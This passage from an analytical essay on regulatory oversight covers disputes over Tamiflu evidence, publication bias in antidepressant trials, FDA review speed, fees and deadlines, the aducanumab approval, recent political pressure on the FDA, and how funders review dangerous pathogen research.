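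Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech (2014), replied that it stood behind the data and that regulators in more than 100 countries had approved the drug. Those approvals did not answer the criticism, because a regulator could approve oseltamivir for shortening flu without accepting that it kept people out of hospital.

### The Lancet's analysis

*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015), published in the *Lancet*, gave a more favorable analysis, using Roche's individual data on 4,328 patients in nine trials. Among patients with confirmed flu, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours and cut hospital admissions from 1.7 percent to 0.6 percent. This analysis too found more nausea and vomiting, but no psychiatric effects. According to the study's acknowledgments, reproduced by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM, 2015), Roche paid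 for the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, and neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis. The *Lancet* later printed four letters about the study, two of them from Cochrane reviewers, and a reply from Dobson's team.

Much of the disagreement about symptoms comes from which patients each team counted. When Dobson and colleagues included everyone in the trials, infected or not, the gain fell to 17.8 hours, close to Cochrane's 16.8. An antiviral can't help someone who doesn't have the virus, which is a reason to count only infected patients, but doctors often have to prescribe the drug before they know who is infected.

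Roche's trials could also have misclassified some treated patients as uninfected, including some who went into hospital. The trials counted patients as infected if a laboratory grew the virus from their samples or if their antibodies rose at least fourfold. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* that oseltamivir may itself reduce this rise.

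If five such patients belonged in the oseltamivir group in Kaiser's analysis, its admissions would rise from 9 to 14, and chance could then explain the difference from the placebo group. There is little sign of this in Kaiser's figures. Among patients without confirmed flu, 1.9 percent of those on the drug and 1.7 percent of those on the placebo went into hospital, and misclassification would have produced a wider gap. But these numbers are too small to rule out misclassification.

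Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients, including newer trials that Roche had not sponsored. Patients on oseltamivir had a 21 percent lower risk of hospital admission, but the plausible range ran from 52 percent lower to 29 percent higher. In Roche's trials, the drug appeared to halve the risk. When the researchers counted everyone enrolled in those trials, the reduction shrank to 32 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

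Even 15 trials were too few to show whether oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions, because only 0.8 percent of patients in the comparison groups were admitted. Researchers would need almost 12,000 infected patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

Hanula and colleagues could do this work only because the *BMJ* had put Roche's study reports online. Eight of their 15 trials came from unpublished reports. The researchers found the hospital admissions in the descriptions of serious adverse events, then used patients' identification numbers to check whether each patient had tested positive for flu.

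### Evidence on deaths

Too few patients in the trials went into hospital for anyone to learn much about deaths. Muthuri, Venkatesan and colleagues instead collected the records of 29,234 people in hospital with pandemic flu for their paper *Effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors in reducing mortality in hospitalised influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 patients*. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death were 19 percent lower with oseltamivir or a similar drug than without one, and 50 percent lower if treatment started within two days of falling ill. They found no significant effect in children. Roche funded the study but had no role in it and no access to the data.

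Doctors in these hospitals chose who received the drug. Muthuri and colleagues adjusted for how ill each patient was, but hospitals recorded severity in different ways. Only 128 of the 401 centres the researchers contacted replied. Patients who started treatment early had also reached a doctor early, which could have helped them in other ways.

The Cochrane reviewers left out all such observational studies as unreliable. Ben Cowling, a flu epidemiologist in Hong Kong, told *Nature* that this was hard to justify when there were so few trials (*Tamiflu report comes under fire*). Cowling's view makes more sense for decisions about stockpiling, because a government can't wait for a trial large enough to measure deaths. But a regulator can fairly demand better evidence from a company that wants to advertise that its drug saves lives.

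Oseltamivir may do little for healthy people at home but still save some patients in hospital. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes the gap between the two sets of results as unexplained and recommends keeping stockpiles for severe cases. The National Audit Office also thought stockpiling was probably justified, even on more cautious assumptions about the drug. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* repeats the charge that governments wasted billions of euros. The evidence doesn't establish that the money was wasted, but it does show that governments spent it without being able to check their main reason for doing so.

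### Agencies with different files

The FDA had been more skeptical all along. It knew of the ten trials in Kaiser's analysis and concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications. Roche (2001) warned on the American label that serious bacterial infections can accompany flu and that Tamiflu "has not been shown to prevent such complications." In 2000 the FDA cited the company for claiming otherwise. The EMA, by contrast, accepted a statement in its official product summary that the drug significantly reduced complications.

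The FDA and the EMA had looked at different evidence. According to the National Audit Office, the FDA asked for data on each patient when a company first applied, but the EMA and the British regulator did not. The European agencies would have needed more analysts to use that data.

But different files can't explain why American agencies disagreed with one another. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), expected oseltamivir to reduce hospital admissions and save lives. The CDC said in a 2015 campaign that antivirals could "save lives". The FDA told the *BMJ* that nobody had proved oseltamivir affected admissions or deaths, as Lenzer reported in *Why aren't the US Centers for Disease Control and Food and Drug Administration...* (2015). The CDC's director cited observational studies and Dobson's analysis.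 An FDA spokeswoman suggested that the CDC might have considered studies that the FDA had never received.

The FDA could punish Roche for overstating the evidence, but according to Doshi and colleagues it never challenged the health department or the CDC for making bolder claims than Roche's. The government spent more than a billion dollars on oseltamivir even though the FDA's doubts were on the drug's public label the whole time.

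Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, had a similar problem. It had no right to see what companies had given regulators, so it relied on a declaration from the company's British medical director, who might not know about research done abroad. Members of Parliament later recommended that NICE obtain the full methods and results of every trial of a treatment it reviews, according to UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*.

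### Antidepressants in journals and in FDA files

In a 2008 study of 12 antidepressants, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the matching journal articles to measure how much a regulator's files can add to the published record. The FDA's files were more complete because the agency required companies to register in advance every trial they intended to use to win approval.

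The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 remained unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that presented the result as positive, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. A doctor who read every article would therefore have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 percent, appeared successful, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's files. Overall, the drugs' effect looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

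Unpublished trials account for only part of this exaggeration. Some published articles reported only selected analyses. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, fluoxetine's effect was 10 percent smaller in the FDA's data than in journals, even though journals had published the results of every fluoxetine trial in the study. Nefazodone's effect was 41 percent smaller in the FDA's data.

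The problem may have become less severe. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of drugs approved after 2008 and found that journals had published 25 of the 52 negative or questionable trials in the combined group. If both studies counted the older trials the same way, journals published 11 of the 16 such trials of newer drugs and 14 of the 36 of older ones.

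### Registration, results and full reports

Trial registration is one possible reason for the improvement. A company or university lists a trial and its main outcome in a public registry, so others know the trial exists and can notice if the outcome later changes. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, two years before the American law that followed the rofecoxib scandal. That law generally gives sponsors a year after a trial's completion to post a summary of the results.

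Many sponsors miss that deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due on the American registry. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and for 64 percent when late reports are included. Companies did better than universities.

Even a complete registry would leave out much of what the Cochrane reviewers needed. Researchers at IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments, checked documents from 16 of its drug assessments for 12 basic items, such as how a trial assigned patients to groups and recorded side effects. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, registry entries on 51 percent and journal articles on 46 percent, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. A registry entry would have shown that an unpublished Tamiflu trial existed, but probably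 not that its investigators had no definition of pneumonia.

The EMA went furthest toward publishing the full reports. In 2014 it adopted a policy of putting them online after it decides on a drug, with personal details and some commercial information removed. The policy covers applications made from 2015. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in 2023, starting with drugs that contain new active ingredients. The FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves but does not routinely publish the companies' reports.

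The European policy has so far provided reports but not the individual patient data that Dobson and colleagues used. It also excludes applications made before 2015, which include those for most drugs now in use. A researcher with doubts about an older drug must still ask a regulator or the manufacturer for the reports, as the Cochrane reviewers did.

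## How drug regulators err: delay, fees, deadlines and pressure

The cases of rofecoxib and oseltamivir support having a stronger regulator. But many economists think the FDA's worst mistake is keeping good drugs from patients for too long. These delays attract little notice because patients who die waiting for a good drug look like everyone else who died of the disease. Critics of the FDA say these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard" (for example, FEE's *A Deadly Caution*, 2015).

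Suppose a first trial suggests that a heart drug will save 5,000 lives a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that it will instead kill 5,000 people a year. A second trial would settle the question in two years. On average, waiting for it would prevent 1,000 deaths from the drug but allow 9,000 that the drug would have prevented (90 percent of 10,000). Yet nobody would blame the regulator for waiting, whereas approving the drug now would carry a 10 percent chance of a scandal.

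### Peltzman and the drug lag

Sam Peltzman tried to measure this hidden harm in his 1973 study of the 1962 drug law. He built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies introduced each year before the law, based mainly on the size of the market, and used it to predict how many they would have introduced after 1962 without the law. The model predicted little change, but the number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

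That fall would have been welcome if the missing drugs were ineffective. To test this, Peltzman assumed that doctors learn from experience, so sales of an ineffective drug should soon collapse. He found that new drugs held their sales about as well before the law as after it, and concluded that the law had kept out good and bad drugs alike. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he estimated that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put its net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

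The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. He found that in the decade after 1962, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap he called the "drug lag". One of his examples was practolol, a heart drug known as a beta-blocker, which he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Later trials showed that other beta-blockers do save lives after heart attacks.

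Peltzman's critics objected that other things also changed in the 1960s. Thalidomide had made companies more cautious, and they may already have made the easiest discoveries. British companies faced the same science without the American law, so economists compared the two countries. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. That supports Peltzman's estimate of the cost, but it also means that his model overstated the law's share of the decline.

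Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn which drugs work is weaker. Doctors were still widely prescribing Upjohn's antibiotic combination Panalba when the expert panels judged it ineffective, yet his test would have counted its steady sales as evidence that it worked. He probably underestimated how many useless drugs doctors prescribed before 1962, and so how much patients gained from the law. This makes his estimate of the law's net cost unreliable, but the number of new drugs did fall, and some of the missing ones would have saved lives.

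### A threshold for each disease

Whether the FDA is too cautious also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict the statistical test for a new drug should be if the only aim were to minimise harm to patients. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefiting them, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease.

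In an earlier version of the work, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on deaths and disability to measure both harms on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, rejecting a good drug is slightly less harmful than approving a useless one. They then looked for the trial size and the threshold that would do the least total harm, counting the patients who wait while a trial recruits.

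| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual threshold is 2.5 percent for every disease. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues calculated thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the FDA is too lenient on drugs for prostate cancer, breast cancer and diabetes, although its opponents cite the pancreatic cancer range as proof that it is too strict.

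The figures depend on the assumption that half of the drugs entering these trials work. In that case, a 27.9 percent threshold would pass about 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones out of every 100. If only 10 in 100 worked, it would pass 10 good ones and 25 useless ones, and the best threshold would be stricter. The calculation also ignores how companies would respond. If a trial cost $30 million and a useless drug had a 27.9 percent chance of passing, a company could expect to profit from testing a drug it knew to be useless if approval was worth more than about $108 million. The calculated thresholds are therefore too generous for the deadliest diseases. The case for looser thresholds for deadlier diseases still holds, and the FDA already acts on it to some extent when it accepts earlier or thinner evidence for drugs against fatal cancers.

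### What companies get for their fees

Some delay comes from understaffing rather than caution. In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, largely because it had too few reviewers. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies now pay fees that let the agency hire more staff, and in return the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. The average review time fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadline is now ten months for most drugs and six for priority drugs.

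The fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the drug review program in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*.

A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and then pays a yearly fee for each product on the market. The FDA pools these fees and aims to collect a total set by a formula in the law, so it loses almost no money directly when it refuses a drug.

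The companies' influence comes from the way Congress renews the law. The law expires every five years, and if Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose its power to collect the fees. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate the deadlines, the rules for meetings with companies and other working practices. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had generally accepted their agreements unchanged.

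The latest talks with industry took 127 sessions, Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups were consulted separately. At one of these meetings, in April, consumer groups said independent researchers need access to data, according to the FDA (2026). The seventh, in May, was scheduled for half an hour to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over, according to the FDA's summary of that meeting (2026).

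Companies also won a concession on trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that a proposed $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trial overseas had become a $2 million discount for running it in the United States. The version published in August would halve the application fee if at least one early trial were held in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The agreement would also pay outsiders to study how the FDA and companies could reduce avoidable refusals and missed deadlines. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reported that the main review deadlines would stay the same. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, and the current law expires that September.

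Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The fee talks are a mild form of capture because they give companies a say in how the FDA works that patients don't have. But the talks don't cover individual drugs, and the agency still turns down a substantial share of applications in the first round of review.

The evidence on whether faster reviews harmed patients is mostly reassuring. BIO (2026), a trade group that helped negotiate the fees, says that these fees have largely eliminated the drug lag. BIO has an interest in saying this, but the fall in review times is well documented. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.5 percent of the drugs approved in the first eight years of the fees, compared with 3.1 percent of those approved in the eight years before. These were only 9 and 6 withdrawals,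 so the difference means little. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

### Approvals just before the deadline

However, an average can hide a problem with particular drugs. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. They found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in those two months as at other times, CTV News reported. They also found that 14 percent of the drugs approved then later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The study counted a drug as having serious problems if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind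 on an American label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, pointed out that her staff could always refuse a drug if they weren't ready to approve it.

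Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrections reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few more could change the result noticeably.

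A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found the same pattern among 337 drugs after adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study also showed that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, a rush that did not occur before 1992.

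Part of the explanation is probably that the FDA approves the easy drugs early, which leaves the risky ones for the last weeks before the deadline. But the comparison group also included drugs that missed the deadline, and those should have been at least as difficult. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about warnings and how to manage a drug's risks.

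A few more weeks of review would not have prevented every failure. Rofecoxib was approved near a deadline, but no trial had yet revealed its danger to the heart. Where haste does matter, Carpenter and his co-authors preferred more staff to tighter deadlines. They argued in 2008 that this would keep reviews just as fast without the added risk, according to Psychiatric Times. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that investors and patient groups start to voice their views as a deadline approaches, and that an agency anxious about its reputation wants to avoid their criticism. Fear of blame can therefore slow a regulator early in a review and rush it near the end.

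### Aducanumab

The FDA had plenty of time to consider aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. After analysing more data, the company announced that one had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose did not slow decline in the other trial.

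The FDA then worked with Biogen on how to interpret the results, and they wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed with the document's favourable conclusions. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the successful trial could be treated as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

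In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but switched to accelerated approval because the drug removed clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to slow the disease. The FDA had not asked the advisers about this argument, and three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to complete a trial to confirm the benefit. About 40 percent of patients on the high dose had shown swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though many had no symptoms.

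Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that the agency had not properly recorded some of its contacts. They also found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route and approved it about three weeks later. The FDA replied that it had based the decision on science and that talking often to companies is part of its job.

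The FDA had some reason to approve aducanumab. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and patient groups had campaigned for this one. Two later drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials. But those trials could not show that aducanumab worked, and the FDA could have asked Biogen for a third trial, as several critics wanted.

European regulators and Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, then made the decision the FDA had avoided. The Europeans rejected the drug, and Medicare agreed to pay for it only in clinical trials. Few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so the trial will not establish whether the drug worked.

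### Political control since 2025

A regulator can also be too close to the government. The FDA is part of the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. Seven former commissioners urged Congress in 2019 to give the agency more protection from political pressure.

Since January 2025 the FDA has lost more than 3,000 employees through cuts and departures, and six people had led its drug center by July 2026, Beasley reported in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*. Vinay Prasad left the agency in April 2026, and Martin Makary resigned as commissioner in May. Richard Pazdur, the former longtime head of the FDA's cancer division, and other former officials complained that Makary and his department heads had made key decisions on drugs and vaccines themselves. A health department spokeswoman said this misrepresented the work of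 its career scientists.

In August President Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, to lead the FDA, according to WTOP News' *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide* (2026). Lupkin (2026) reported in *White House withdraws nominee for FDA commissioner* that the White House withdrew the nomination in November, shortly before an expected committee vote.

The clearest change in the rules is a voucher program that began in 2025. It promises a decision within one or two months to companies that serve national priorities, such as making drugs in the United States or lowering their prices. These aims may be worthwhile, but they have no bearing on whether a drug is safe or effective, and the vouchers give officials a favour to trade. Newsday's opinion article *FDA turmoil* (2026) alleges that the administration has tied certain approvals to political considerations. Nobody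 has yet shown that the vouchers led the FDA to approve a drug it would otherwise have refused.

The FDA has struggled to replace the staff it lost. In November it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), though it has kept up its pace of approvals so far. Money is not the immediate problem. At the end of fiscal 2025 the agency held $414 million in unspent drug fees, up from $297 million a year earlier, although it could not legally spend about $79 million of that. The proposed fee agreement would reserve money to bring the review staff back to its 2025 level.

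### Which errors independence can explain

The FDA's independence, and the fear of blame that comes with it, explains only some of its delays. Review times fell by about 40 percent in the decade after the agency began charging drug companies fees, while the law still required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Much of the earlier delay was therefore time spent waiting for a reviewer, which more reviewers could shorten without lowering the standard.

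The extra safety problems near deadlines also seem to result more from too little staff time than from too much or too little independence. Aducanumab, by contrast, received an unusual amount of attention from the FDA, and the agency's statistical reviewer and outside advisers identified the weakness in the evidence. Senior officials who had worked closely with the company overruled them. More staff would not have helped unless those who doubted the drug had also had more power over the decision.

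Congress could end the FDA's dependence on company fees by giving it about $1.4 billion more a year in public money. The agency would then have less reason to please the industry, but a president or Congress that disliked its decisions could more easily cut its budget, and patients might again wait longer for new drugs.

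## Review of dangerous pathogen research by its funders

Drug companies pay most of the cost of the FDA's reviews, whereas in research on dangerous pathogens, the agency that reviews an experiment also funds it. In the United States this is usually the NIH, and in particular its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). American scientists don't need a general licence to make a virus more dangerous, but they have to accept the government's conditions if they want its grants.

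### From declaration to grant

Suppose a university virologist wants to find out which mutations would help a bird flu virus infect human cells. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which agencies are still putting into effect, requires her to first state in writing whether the work could make the virus dangerous enough to fall under the policy. If it could, she and a committee at her university must weigh the work's risks and benefits before she applies for a grant. A university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

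Two local committees may examine the project. NIH requires every institution it funds for work with altered genetic material to have an institutional biosafety committee. This committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and checks matters such as containment and training. A second committee, the institutional review entity, considers whether the research could cause wider harm. The 2026 policy requires this second committee to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest in the project. The committee may also include local residents.

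The local committees have a veto in practice. NIH officials said they would not fund a proposal that the responsible committee had not approved, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But many committee members work for the university that would receive the grant.

At NIH, outside scientists score each proposal and can recommend rejecting it if the research could endanger the public. Agency staff check the applicant's declaration of risk and may decide that the project is riskier than declared. Projects that raise concern then go to a central panel for advice. Since 2017 this panel has belonged to NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but the new policy replaces it with a government-wide board.

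| Stage | Who judges | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The scientist who would lead the project | Only to propose the experiment |
| Local review | Committees at the scientist's institution | Approval, without which NIH won't fund the project |
| Screening | Outside scientists and agency staff | The agency can reject the proposal; the outside scientists only advise |
| Central review | HHS officials under the 2017 rules; officials and outside experts under the 2026 policy | Nothing directly, because they only make a recommendation |
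| Funding decision | The funding agency | Its own money |

### The pause and the commissioned study

Central review grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2012 HHS-funded scientists published experiments that had enabled the virus to spread through the air between ferrets. In the autumn of 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The funding pause required no new law because the government was only declining to spend its own money.

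During the pause, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of such research. Gryphon delivered its final report, about 1,000 pages long, in 2016. The firm was not applying for grants to do the research, but NIH chose and paid it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee that NIH administers, advised on the study's design. Gryphon compared types of experiment and left the government to decide what to fund. A commissioned assessment can give a funder better evidence, but the funder still has to judge each application and can ignore the assessment.

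The advisory board drew on Gryphon's work when it recommended that experts from several fields review the riskiest projects before anyone funded them. It also asked the government to consider ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. HHS adopted the review before funding in its 2017 framework, which covered only research that HHS might fund.

Under the framework, a funding agency had to refer to the HHS panel any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question equally well. These criteria put the burden of proof on the scientists, much as drug law puts it on the sponsor. But the agency did not have to follow the panel's advice, and the panel could consider only the projects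 the agency sent it.

### Four referrals

The panel reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the reviews. Two were studies of how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. Both were funded before the pause, during which they had to spend the money on other work. In 2018 the panel found them acceptable with changes. NIAID wrote those changes into the grants and released the money in 2019.

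The panel found the risky parts of the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but did not fund any of the 2024 project.

GAO gave a different account of the 2019 project in its 2023 report. It said the panel would have accepted the experiment with extra precautions, and that NIH funded the project only after the scientists switched to methods that avoided the enhanced pathogen. In both accounts, NIH did not go ahead with work that the panel had rejected. But outsiders can't tell whether the panel or NIH was more cautious, because HHS doesn't publish the panel's deliberations.

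The 2017 framework, which led to four referrals, had a much narrower scope than a separate policy on research that others could misuse. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by that separate policy, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that NIAID kept dangerous projects from the panel. The count of referrals also leaves out projects that changed early. NIAID's screening committee could offer scientists a choice between going to the panel, removing the risky experiment and submitting a new proposal, and some may have removed the experiment to avoid another review.

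### What the auditors found

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized HHS for never defining "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". An experiment with a 30 percent chance of creating a pandemic virus would not be referred under either reading. Because the department's rule was unclear, NIAID had sensibly told its own staff to refer doubtful cases.

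The auditors also couldn't judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because HHS kept its membership secret. Officials said agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold members' names but a weak one to withhold their qualifications. GAO recommended that HHS define the term and disclose more about the panel's expertise and methods, but HHS had done neither as of December 2025.

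The 2026 audit found a similar problem across the department. Agencies told the White House about the risks they had found in certain projects and the precautions they had required, but didn't tell the public. FDA officials, whose agency also conducts some pathogen research, said they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to.

In January 2023 the HHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit of NIH grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had proposed combining parts of different bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. An NIH committee let the work proceed during the funding pause. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, describes the committee's vetting as informal.

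NIH later decided that the project did not meet the 2017 definition and did not refer it to the HHS panel. NIH required EcoHealth to report any unexpectedly fast viral growth, but the Inspector General found that NIH gave limited guidance on how to comply. EcoHealth submitted one progress report almost two years late, and NIH was slow to ask for it. The audit showed that a funder can impose a sensible condition and then fail to enforce it. It covered NIH's supervision of the grants and did not examine the origin of COVID-19.

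### Can a funder judge its own projects?

NIAID exists to support research on infectious diseases, and its staff chose which proposed projects would face a second review. Each referral could delay work they already thought worthwhile. White House guidance in 2017 suggested giving such reviews to offices that didn't report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. The HHS panel was separate from NIAID but depended on NIAID to send it cases.

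NIH also runs its own laboratories. Until September 2022, it did not explicitly require its internal review committee to check these laboratories' projects for experiments that fell under the 2017 framework.

This conflict of interest is milder than a company's. NIH makes no profit from an experiment, and because it rejects most applications, it can fund a safer project instead of a dangerous one. A company that holds back a finished product may lose everything it spent on development. NIH officials are more likely to be biased by their belief in the research, or by reluctance to admit that an earlier grant was a mistake. David Graham complained of a similar reluctance at the FDA after rofecoxib was withdrawn.

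Such beliefs can decide a case, because experts disagree about the benefits. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. A panel of the four who said it had helped might approve an experiment that the other four would refuse.

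Funder review also has advantages. Officials and reviewers who know the field can suggest a safer virus or a different method before work starts. Three of the four projects that went to the HHS panel changed or dropped their riskiest parts and still received some money. A regulator that could only approve or reject a whole project might have blocked the useful parts as well.

A funder also has strong leverage over universities that depend on grants, and it can use that leverage without new legislation. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. But the next administration can easily replace rules that didn't need a vote in Congress.

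### New rules since 2024

In May 2024 the Biden White House issued a broader policy for all federal funders, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. It covered more pathogens and made scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects, with a department-level review for the most dangerous. The 2017 rules remained in force while the Trump administration considered whether to keep the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

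On May 5, a day before the new policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The replacement took more than 14 months. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, Huxiu reported. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH had referred four projects in seven years, and it paused these 40 mainly because the White House wanted a stricter approach.

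The July 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide board must review any project that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days. The board will publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. Funding agencies must also send the board scientists' declarations, including those that deny any danger, and the board may audit up to a quarter of these denials at random. It will therefore depend less than the HHS panel on funders to refer cases, but a scientist who makes a false denial will still have at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding a random audit.

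HHS promises an impartial evaluation in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR's summary of the new rules. But the funding agencies set up the review board, and government officials can sit on it. The board makes recommendations, and the agencies make the final decision. The policy leaves some doubt about whether an agency could fund a project against the board's advice. One passage allows funding only after the board's "review and recommendation", and another says the recommendation informs the agency's decision. An agency that went against the board would at least risk public embarrassment when the board published its annual report.

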